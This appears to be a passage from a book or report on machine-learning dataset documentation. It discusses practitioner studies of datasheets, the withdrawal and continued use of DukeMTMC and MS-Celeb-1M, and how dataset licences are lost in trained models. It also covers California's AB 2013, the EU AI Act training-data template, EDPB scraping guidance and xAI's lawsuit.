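Boyd wrote her datasheet carefully, but engineers at work may have to rely on much poorer ones. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large international technology company in the summer of 2020. They then asked the practitioners to fill in an earlier, 51-question version of the datasheet for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again. Eight chose private data from the company's users and devices.

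The practitioners mostly wanted to document whether they had permission to use a dataset. They gave much less thought to whether anyone should use it and what could go wrong. The interviewers had to prompt them, some more than once, before they connected the questions with responsible AI. Even a participant trained as their team's responsible AI contact mentioned the subject only after prompting.

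| Datasheet question | How participants reacted |
|---|---|
| Are there tasks the dataset should not be used for? | Five answered with some version of "no"; others mentioned only restrictions from policies or regulations |
| Has anyone analysed the impact on data subjects? | One objected to speculating about harm, because people could abuse any data |
| Could anything about the data lead to harm in future uses? | One found this too broad; two said they couldn't foresee future uses |
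| What has the dataset been used for already? | One feared that a list of past uses would stifle creativity |

The objection to the impact question is partly based on a misreading. The question asks only whether someone has done an impact analysis, so "no" would have been a valid answer. The complaint about having to predict the future is fairer, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge.

Most participants in Heger and colleagues' study answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details that followed. This is particularly damaging for notice and consent, where the request for the exact wording comes in the second part. Only one of the 11 datasheets they analysed was consistently detailed.

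When participants didn't know an answer, they often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Those who worked with processed data often knew little about how it had been collected, and trusted that an earlier team had acted properly. A company that asks such a person to complete the whole datasheet will get poor answers about consent. It would do better to send those questions to the team that collected the data.

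The participants also had little reason to put in more effort. One said that their job was to ship products and that nobody rewarded them for paperwork. Many wanted software to fill in the answers.

Heger and colleagues stress that they weren't evaluating datasheets. They handed out the full list of questions without adapting it or explaining when to answer each one, and 10 of the 14 participants chose data that was still growing, which the format suits poorly. But a busy company could easily introduce datasheets the same way, as a long form with no explanation. Some participants still found the questions thought-provoking.

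A sentence beside each question explaining why it is asked might help. For example, the question about unsuitable tasks could begin, "We ask this so that nobody uses customers' support calls to judge their creditworthiness."

### DukeMTMC, from filming to withdrawal

What happens to a dataset can depend on facts its users never see. On one day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University in the United States used eight cameras to film people walking across campus between classes, recording 85 minutes on each. In September 2016, they and colleagues in Italy published DukeMTMC, a dataset for testing software that follows people from one camera to another. It contained more than two million frames showing about 2,000 people.

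The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reported that the researchers had departed from what the university's review board approved, which was filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data on request. The newspaper's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) added details about what passers-by could have known. Together, the articles answer several datasheet questions.

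| Matter | What the newspaper reported |
|---|---|
| Ethical review | The board approved indoor filming, but the researchers filmed outdoors |
| Notice | Posters at the entrances to the filmed area |
| Consent | The professor in charge did not mention any consent forms |
| Withdrawal | The posters gave contact details for anyone who wanted their data deleted; a co-author said nobody asked to be left out |
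| Distribution | The board approved access on request, but the researchers used a public website |

Datasheets didn't exist in 2016. Writing one would have required the researchers to describe the review and the planned release a few pages apart, and they might have noticed the conflict. But they could also have written "our review board approved the study", which would have reassured readers without revealing the problem. An answer about ethical review should therefore include the conditions of the approval.

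Software companies and government bodies soon used DukeMTMC. The Duke Chronicle cites a count of 143 verified citations by Chinese researchers, almost half the world total, and 57 by American researchers. Four Chinese companies that supplied police with face recognition software had tested their research on DukeMTMC or datasets based on it, as had two Chinese military academies. *Duke MTMC*, a page on the website Exposing.ai, also lists papers from Microsoft and the US Department of Homeland Security. The dataset's licence prohibited commercial use, but that restriction doesn't cover non-commercial use by governments.

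Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the newspaper. He said that the aim had been to study how objects move in video and that he had never worked on face recognition. But the 2016 paper listed security and surveillance among the possible applications, so these uses were at least partly expected.

After press reports in 2019, the review board investigated, and the website came down on April 25. A university vice president said that Duke had no way of knowing what people had done with the data they accessed.

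### Use after withdrawal

Removing the website had limited effect. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed 946 papers that cite DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild or MS-Celeb-1M, or datasets and models derived from them. MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of about ten million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, also disappeared from its website in April 2019.

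| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 275 | 276 | 400 |
| Papers that used the dataset or a derivative | 114 | 179 | 152 |
| Derived datasets found | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| Uses in papers from 2020, after withdrawal | 73 | 54 | Not withdrawn |

The sample covered about a fifth of the relevant papers for the two withdrawn datasets, so the full totals for 2020 would be roughly 370 uses of DukeMTMC and 275 of MS-Celeb-1M. These are underestimates, because the researchers probably missed some derivatives and couldn't see uses outside published research. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they add that many of the later papers using DukeMTMC appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences.

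People could keep using the datasets because copies remained. Peng and colleagues found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, but its images were still available in two derived datasets. MS-Celeb-1M spread more openly. Harvey (2021) reports in *Microsoft Celeb* that it reappeared on a file-sharing site in June 2019 and that people had downloaded it 44 times by June 10. A face recognition competition that October offered a 25-gigabyte file of cropped faces from it. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper using the dataset and released a smaller version of it.

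Some researchers may not have realised that they should stop using these datasets. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which suggests a finished project rather than a problem with consent. The DukeMTMC web address simply stopped working. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, which computer scientists in other countries were unlikely to read.

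Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that there is no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and that creators often withdraw one without explanation. They cite Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, as a better example. Its creators explained that it contained offensive content and asked people to stop using it. The website Papers with Code then put a warning on the dataset's page.

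Creators can record such plans in a datasheet, since one of the maintenance questions asks how they will tell users that a version is obsolete. But a datasheet stored on the dataset's website may disappear with the site, as the official copies of both licences did. Peng and colleagues recommend keeping documentation in a permanent repository and linking to it from papers. Only six of the 60 papers they checked gave the dataset's location, such as a web address.

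### How restrictions get lost in derived datasets and models

Researchers who build on a dataset can change both what it is used for and who has it. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, 21 of which made new applications possible. One derivative added face masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild to help software recognise people who cover their faces. Critics argue that such software violates the privacy of people who want to stay hidden.

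Seven derived datasets added labels. Four labelled people's gender, three labelled their race or ethnicity, and two labelled other attributes such as "attractiveness". A datasheet for the original pictures could accurately record no such labels and still be a poor guide to a derived dataset that adds them. The maker of a derived dataset needs to answer the questions on sensitive data and harm again, while carrying over the original answers on consent and permitted use.

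Developers often released models without the terms of use that applied to the training data. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited distributing the dataset or its derivatives. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories with models that others had trained on it. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 used licences that permit commercial use. This is a small sample, but a later and much larger audit by Jewitt and colleagues also found that most restrictions on datasets are dropped from the models trained on them.

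Developers' explanations suggest that convenience plays a part. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions about whether companies may use models trained on non-commercial data. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to the models, since it would be "extremely inconvenient" if they did. Representatives of two popular programming tools, Keras and PyTorch, said that such use was generally allowed but declined to give an official answer. These comments are anecdotal and don't settle the legal question, but they suggest that creators who want to restrict models should say so explicitly.

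Warnings can also come too late. Labeled Faces in the Wild was released in 2007, when face recognition software was too inaccurate for most commercial uses. The best accuracy on its easiest task rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021, and companies began advertising their scores. Only three of the 38 results added to the dataset's website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

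In 2019, the dataset's makers added a warning that nobody should use it to conclude that a system is ready for commercial use. They mentioned the dataset's lack of diversity, although in 2007 they had presented the variety of its pictures as a strength compared with laboratory photographs. Even an excellent datasheet from 2007 would probably have lacked this warning. Someone has to revisit a datasheet's answers as the technology improves, but people who downloaded the dataset years earlier have little reason to check for changes.

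### Datasheets written by outsiders

For many older datasets, the only datasheet comes from people who didn't make the dataset. BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 self-published books, is the best-known example. Its makers released it in 2015 with little documentation, and Google and OpenAI used it to train early language models, including BERT and the first GPT. In 2021, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent published a datasheet for it. They found that it contained thousands of duplicate books, heavily overrepresented some genres, and probably violated the copyright restrictions of many books.

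Outsiders can find such problems by comparing files and reading the copyright notices inside the books. It is harder for them to say whether people were notified of the data collection, as was also true of the trial datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild.

Longjohn and colleagues argue that retrospective datasheets reveal warning signs that could have led people to find problems sooner. They also use German Credit to show how little a correction may achieve. Nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from this dataset, and its documentation had other errors too. Ulrike Groemping traced the papers that described the dataset's origins and found that eight variables had wrong or mixed-up codes.

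| Code for housing | Meaning in the repository's documentation | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rents | Lives rent-free |
| 2 | Owns | Rents |
| 3 | Lives rent-free | Owns |

A bank's engineer who trusted the documentation would have mistaken every homeowner for someone living rent-free. Groemping added a corrected version to the repository in 2019, but the faulty 1994 version remained in wide use. Longjohn and colleagues, who help run such repositories, recommend that the repositories collect users' error reports and clearly number each version. A warning on the download page would reach people who never see a critical paper about the dataset.

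### Whether documentation changes which dataset people choose

The evidence on whether documentation affects engineers' decisions to keep or replace a dataset is indirect. Boyd's four participants considered replacing their dataset, but they had no other dataset to compare it with and no employer waiting for the result. One team in Heger and colleagues' study faced this decision at work, after building a model on a dataset whose origin nobody had documented. A member described the data as very useful but "useless just because there was no documentation on it". The team then began writing its own short datasheets about where data came from.

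That team cared about provenance. Others at the company wanted to know about approved uses, so answers about permission may influence choices more than answers about risks to data subjects. Some colleagues hardly read documentation. One participant complained that people glance at the team's wiki page and then arrange a meeting to ask questions.

Hugging Face's most downloaded datasets have the most complete descriptions, but that doesn't show that the descriptions attracted users. Creators may describe a dataset more fully once it becomes popular.

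In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) examined what engineers could do with a datasheet after choosing a dataset. They analysed ten datasheets and ten model cards, which are similar documents about models, and found many statements that engineers could turn into product requirements. For example, a statement that a dataset has few pictures of children could become a requirement that the product pass a separate test on children's faces. But they deliberately looked for high-quality documents, and they didn't study whether anyone chose a dataset because of its datasheet.

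None of these studies gave people several datasets and recorded which they picked. An experiment could offer engineers two face datasets with equally good datasheets, one made from photographs of paid volunteers who consented and the other from scraped photographs. Researchers could vary how accurate a model each dataset produces and measure how much accuracy engineers would give up to use the dataset collected with consent. Another group could get the same datasets with the consent answers left blank, to show whether those answers affected their choice.

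## What disclosure laws ask

Companies can ignore voluntary documentation, and Timnit Gebru concluded in 2022 that only regulation would change their incentives. California and the European Union now require AI developers to publish some of the information that datasheets contain. California enacted its law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in September 2024. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a public summary of the content used to train a model, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025.

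Both laws put the duty on the developer of the finished system or model. The developer has to summarise everything that went into training, which may include datasets made by other people, and for those it relies on the datasets' documentation. CommonPool's creators wrote only that sensitive data was "highly likely", so a company that trained a model on CommonPool can't be much more exact unless it audits the images itself.

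### California's twelve items

The main duty is in California's *Civil Code section 3111*. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post documentation on their websites before they offer Californians a generative AI system, whether free or paid. The duty covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and applies again with each substantial modification. Small companies and freely downloadable models get no general exemption, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). The law does exempt systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

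Developers must provide a "high-level summary" that covers twelve items:

| Subject | What developers must state |
|---|---|
| People | Whether the datasets include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information |
| Origin and rights | The datasets' sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed them; whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent |
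| Dates | When collection took place and whether it continues; when the developer first used the datasets |
| Content and processing | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; how many data points they have, in ranges if necessary; the types of data; any cleaning; any use of synthetic data |

None of the items mentions scraping. A developer that copied millions of web pages has to name the source, but doesn't have to disclose how it got the data or whether the websites objected.

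The item on personal information is also narrower than it looks, because it uses the definition in California's consumer privacy law. That law excludes information that a business reasonably believes people have lawfully made public themselves, or that comes from widely distributed media. A developer that scraped a million public profiles could arguably answer "no". The legal definition now includes the reasoning that Gebru and colleagues used for Labeled Faces in the Wild, that the data was already public. The datasheet has no such exclusion, so the developer would still have to answer "yes" to its question about whether individuals can be identified.

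AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, an analysis for the state Assembly identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor compliance.

### The European template

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks), including open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what these providers must publish on their websites and wherever they distribute the model.

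The duty began on August 2, 2025, for new models. Providers of older ones have until August 2, 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to find. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

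The level of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Other public datasets | A general description, which may mention personal data |
| Data licensed commercially from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description that should mention kinds of content, such as personal data |
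| Websites the provider scraped | Crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; months of collection; types of content and website; the main domain names |
| The provider's own users | Whether it trained on their prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models, or a description if they aren't on the market |

A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the provider's public data of one kind, such as images. A provider therefore names at most 33 datasets of each kind. This list is the template's most useful link to datasheets, because anyone who sees CommonPool on it can read what its creators disclosed in its documentation.

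The questions on scraping are much better than California's. Providers must explain how their crawlers handled robots.txt, passwords and paywalls. They must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, while smaller companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company scraped three million domains, it would list 300,000, but a start-up that scraped the same domains would list 1,000. The diabetes forum, with 50,000 posts, would probably appear on the large company's list, since most websites are smaller, but not on the start-up's.

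The Commission recommends that providers answer requests about unlisted domains from people with a legitimate interest. Answering is voluntary, and the wording concerns works that rightsholders have put online, so a patient who asks about their own posts may get no reply.

The European Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders already know what they licensed. That is a fair reason not to make a photo agency and its customer publish their contract. But the people in the agency's pictures aren't parties to the contract, and they can't learn from the summary that a company has trained a model on their faces.

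Providers must also describe how they respected copyright holders' refusals to allow text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. There is no equivalent question about people who object to the use of their personal data, only an optional box for describing other measures that protect rights.

### Beside the datasheet

| Matter | Datasheet | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|---|
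| Personal data | Whether and how anyone could identify individuals | Whether there is "personal information" | In general descriptions of some datasets |
| Sensitive data | The kinds present | No question | No question |
| Collection | Methods, dates, workers and pay | Dates | Dates; crawlers' behaviour |
| Scraping | Covered by the questions on sources and methods | No separate question | Types of website and main domains |
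| Licensing | Licence, fees and third parties' restrictions | Whether bought or licensed | Whether commercially licensed |
| Notice and consent | Whether, how, and in what exact words | No question | No question |
| Withdrawal | How people can withdraw | No question | No question |
| Impact on people | Any analysis and its outcome | No question | No question |
| Retention | Any limit and how creators enforce it | No question | No question |

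Six of the nine datasheet questions that apply only to data about people have no counterpart in either law: those on sensitive data, notice, consent, withdrawal, impact assessment and retention. NeurIPS left four of them out of its required fields.

California's wording is also weaker. Several of its items begin with "whether" and need only a yes or no, whereas Gebru and colleagues asked for the exact language of a consent form. They had removed direct questions about legal compliance and kept factual ones that a regulator could use, but legislators then asked mainly for facts about ownership.

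The EU's priorities partly explain this. The recital behind the template, a passage that states the law's aims, explicitly mentions copyright holders. The Commission expects the summary to help data subjects exercise their rights by collecting information about scraping and user data in one place. But it states that the summary doesn't replace the information companies must give people under data protection law.

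### What developers have published

OpenAI and xAI have posted summaries for California, and so has Anthropic, according to a commentary by Julius Hattingh. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) describes early compliance as broad and vague. In its summary, OpenAI lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but Orr finds that the company doesn't explicitly say whether it captured private information.

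Popular AI adds that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems together and gives a starting date of around 2018. A patient who posted on the diabetes forum in 2021 can therefore tell that their posts fall within that period and the broadest category, but not whether OpenAI copied the forum or which model it might have used the posts for.

It is unclear whether such a summary is detailed enough. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says that AB 2013 doesn't explain how much a "high-level" summary must disclose, and that nobody has issued guidance. In January, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) described the law as modest and reported that California had not yet enforced it.

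### Why "nobody consented" does not mean "unlawful"

Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, a public task, or "legitimate interests". A datasheet has questions about consent but none about which ground the dataset's creators relied on, so even a full answer about consent wouldn't settle whether a company collected the data lawfully.

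The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026. The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web to train generative models, or train them on data others have scraped. The EDPB accepted comments until October 30, so the final text may differ.

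The board considers consent an unlikely ground for scraping, since companies usually can't identify and ask everyone beforehand. It also says that people don't consent to scraping just by putting information online or by having a website without a robots.txt file.

Private companies mostly rely on legitimate interests instead, which requires them to meet three conditions:

- The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify.
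- The processing is necessary. If a narrower scrape or synthetic data would work as well with less intrusion, the company should use that.
- The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh the company's interest.

The third condition depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's example, users of a content-sharing site can expect AI developers to copy their data if the site is open to everyone, doesn't prohibit scraping and warns them that it may happen. They can't reasonably expect this if the site blocks scrapers and tells them that it forbids AI training. A dataset creator's statement about respecting robots.txt is useful evidence of what people could expect, but it doesn't show that they consented.

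Safeguards also matter. In another of the board's examples, a company that collects voice recordings for a voice generator can't rely on legitimate interests because it does nothing to protect the data or prevent misuse. In a further example, a text developer could generally rely on them because it uses only freely accessible material that people plainly made public, excludes copyrighted content unless its owners had left it open to data mining, limits how much the model memorises, and publishes its sources.

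Using health data and other special categories of data requires an additional exception. The board sees some leeway for sensitive data collected despite filtering, by analogy with a 2019 court ruling on search engines. The company must have tried to keep such data out, must delete what it finds, and must stop the model from revealing the rest. This wouldn't help a company that wanted to train a medical chatbot on the diabetes forum, because it would be collecting health data on purpose. It might argue that the patients had manifestly made their illness public, but that would be hard to argue if readers had to log in to see the posts.

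A company that downloads someone else's dataset is normally responsible for its own processing and can't rely on the creator's legal ground. A good datasheet would still supply many of the facts the company needs for the three conditions, such as the data's sources and dates and whether the people in it include children.

### Notice and data minimisation

Companies that don't need consent must still tell people how they use their data. The GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB warns companies outside research and archiving not to use this exception routinely. They should weigh the effort against how not knowing would affect people, considering the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards.

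For example, a developer who collects posts going back 20 years from many websites, without direct identifiers, may publish a general notice instead of contacting everyone. A developer who takes two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, including their full names and email addresses, has to inform each of them. The diabetes forum falls between these two cases, because its users may appear only under usernames but a company could ask the moderators to post a message.

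The general notice must state the purpose, the legal ground, the kinds of personal data and the precise sources. If a full list of sources would take disproportionate effort, the company should list as many as possible, describe the types it left out and explain why. The board recommends a searchable list of web addresses with the dates of collection. For data subjects, this is considerably better than the AI Act template's list of the top 10% of domains. A company that reuses a dataset should also link to whoever scraped it and explain the conditions of collection, which a datasheet could do.

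People who never consented can't withdraw consent, but the GDPR lets them object to processing based on legitimate interests, and a company must tell them about this right. The board suggests a list that people can join to object before scraping begins. An objection made after training has the same weakness as a late withdrawal of consent.

Data minimisation means collecting only the personal data that the purpose requires. The EDPB doesn't read this as a ban on large datasets. Before scraping, companies should set precise collection criteria, consider synthetic data, and exclude sites used mainly by children and sites whose operators clearly oppose scraping. During and after collection, they should filter out items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, and anonymise the rest where feasible.

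Format filters are relatively easy to apply, but while they would catch a social security number in plain text, they would miss one in a photograph of a card, or someone mentioning their daughter's illness. The advice to respect refusals would have more effect on CommonPool, because its download program ignored robots.txt when Hong and colleagues examined it.

### Proposed changes and supervision before launch

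In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus" reforms. The amendment would state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, provided they adopt safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object. It would also create an exception for special-category data that remains in a dataset despite efforts to avoid it. The changes will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on them, and the EDPB's July draft applies the GDPR without them.

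The proposal would give companies a more secure legal ground for using people's scraped data, but they could no longer reject an objection by showing compelling reasons to continue, as they can now. People could hardly use this right to object if they didn't know their data was in the dataset, so notice would matter even more.

Regulators can also see documents that never become public. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviews its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. It is the lead EU supervisor for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Companies consult it voluntarily, and it tries to influence a product's design before any data processing starts.

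The report defines two documents that go further than a public summary. A data protection impact assessment examines how the planned processing could affect people, and the GDPR requires one when the risk to them is likely to be high. A legitimate interests assessment sets out the company's interest, why it needs the data, and how it weighed people's rights. Good documentation for this kind of supervision has to be written while the design can still change, as Gebru and colleagues also wanted for datasheets.

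The public normally sees neither document. The EDPB suggests publishing the impact assessment as one possible safeguard, and a dataset creator who does so could link to it when answering the datasheet's question about impact.

### Contents without reasons

Orr argues that more detailed summaries of the same kind wouldn't make companies accountable. People can know what is in a dataset without knowing why someone included it or how to contest the choice. People create datasets through improvised decisions, which documentation later presents as a tidy sequence, as though nobody could have decided otherwise.

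Web crawlers are his main example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions. A list of domains would show the result, but not whether a company had noticed the imbalance or accepted it to save money.

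The criticism applies to datasheets too, though less strongly, since creators also explain why they made the dataset. But a creator can truthfully report that nobody asked the forum's patients for consent and still leave out how that happened. Perhaps an engineer suggested contacting the moderators, and a manager refused because it would take a month. A record of who decided and what alternatives they rejected would be much more useful to the patients.

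A written account of the options a company turned down would also be more useful to the patients' lawyers. Orr acknowledges that copyright lawsuits have encouraged companies to reveal less, and few will volunteer such an account. Disclosing what a dataset contains is still a necessary start, as the audit of CommonPool showed.

### Trade secrets and the xAI lawsuit

Developers' main objection is that even the current summaries reveal too much. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, just before AB 2013's first deadline. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that developers compete by finding good data that rivals don't use. It says that if it had to publish its sources, rivals could copy them, and the state would have taken valuable property without paying for it. It also says that customers care how a model performs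 and gain little from technical details about its data.

According to Goodwin, the disclosures that xAI objects to on this ground include the number of data points, the types of data, how the datasets serve the model's purpose, and any source more specific than the internet as a whole. The company also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

The trial judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision by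 November 28, according to Popular AI, and developers must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that experts fear a ruling could undermine similar laws across the United States.

California replies that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal. In a brief supporting the state, the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) and others add that the company has already complied without apparent harm. But xAI's published summary lists only broad groups of sources, so its compliance doesn't show what would happen if the state demanded specific ones.

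The trade-secret argument is strongest for a list of unusual sources, which a competitor could use immediately. The European Commission accepted part of the argument when it asked for little about licensed data and only broad ranges for size. The argument is much weaker for the questions that both laws leave out. A developer could write "We asked nobody for consent, and we delete posts from the dataset on request" without revealing to competitors which websites to scrape, and a patient would learn what they most need to know.
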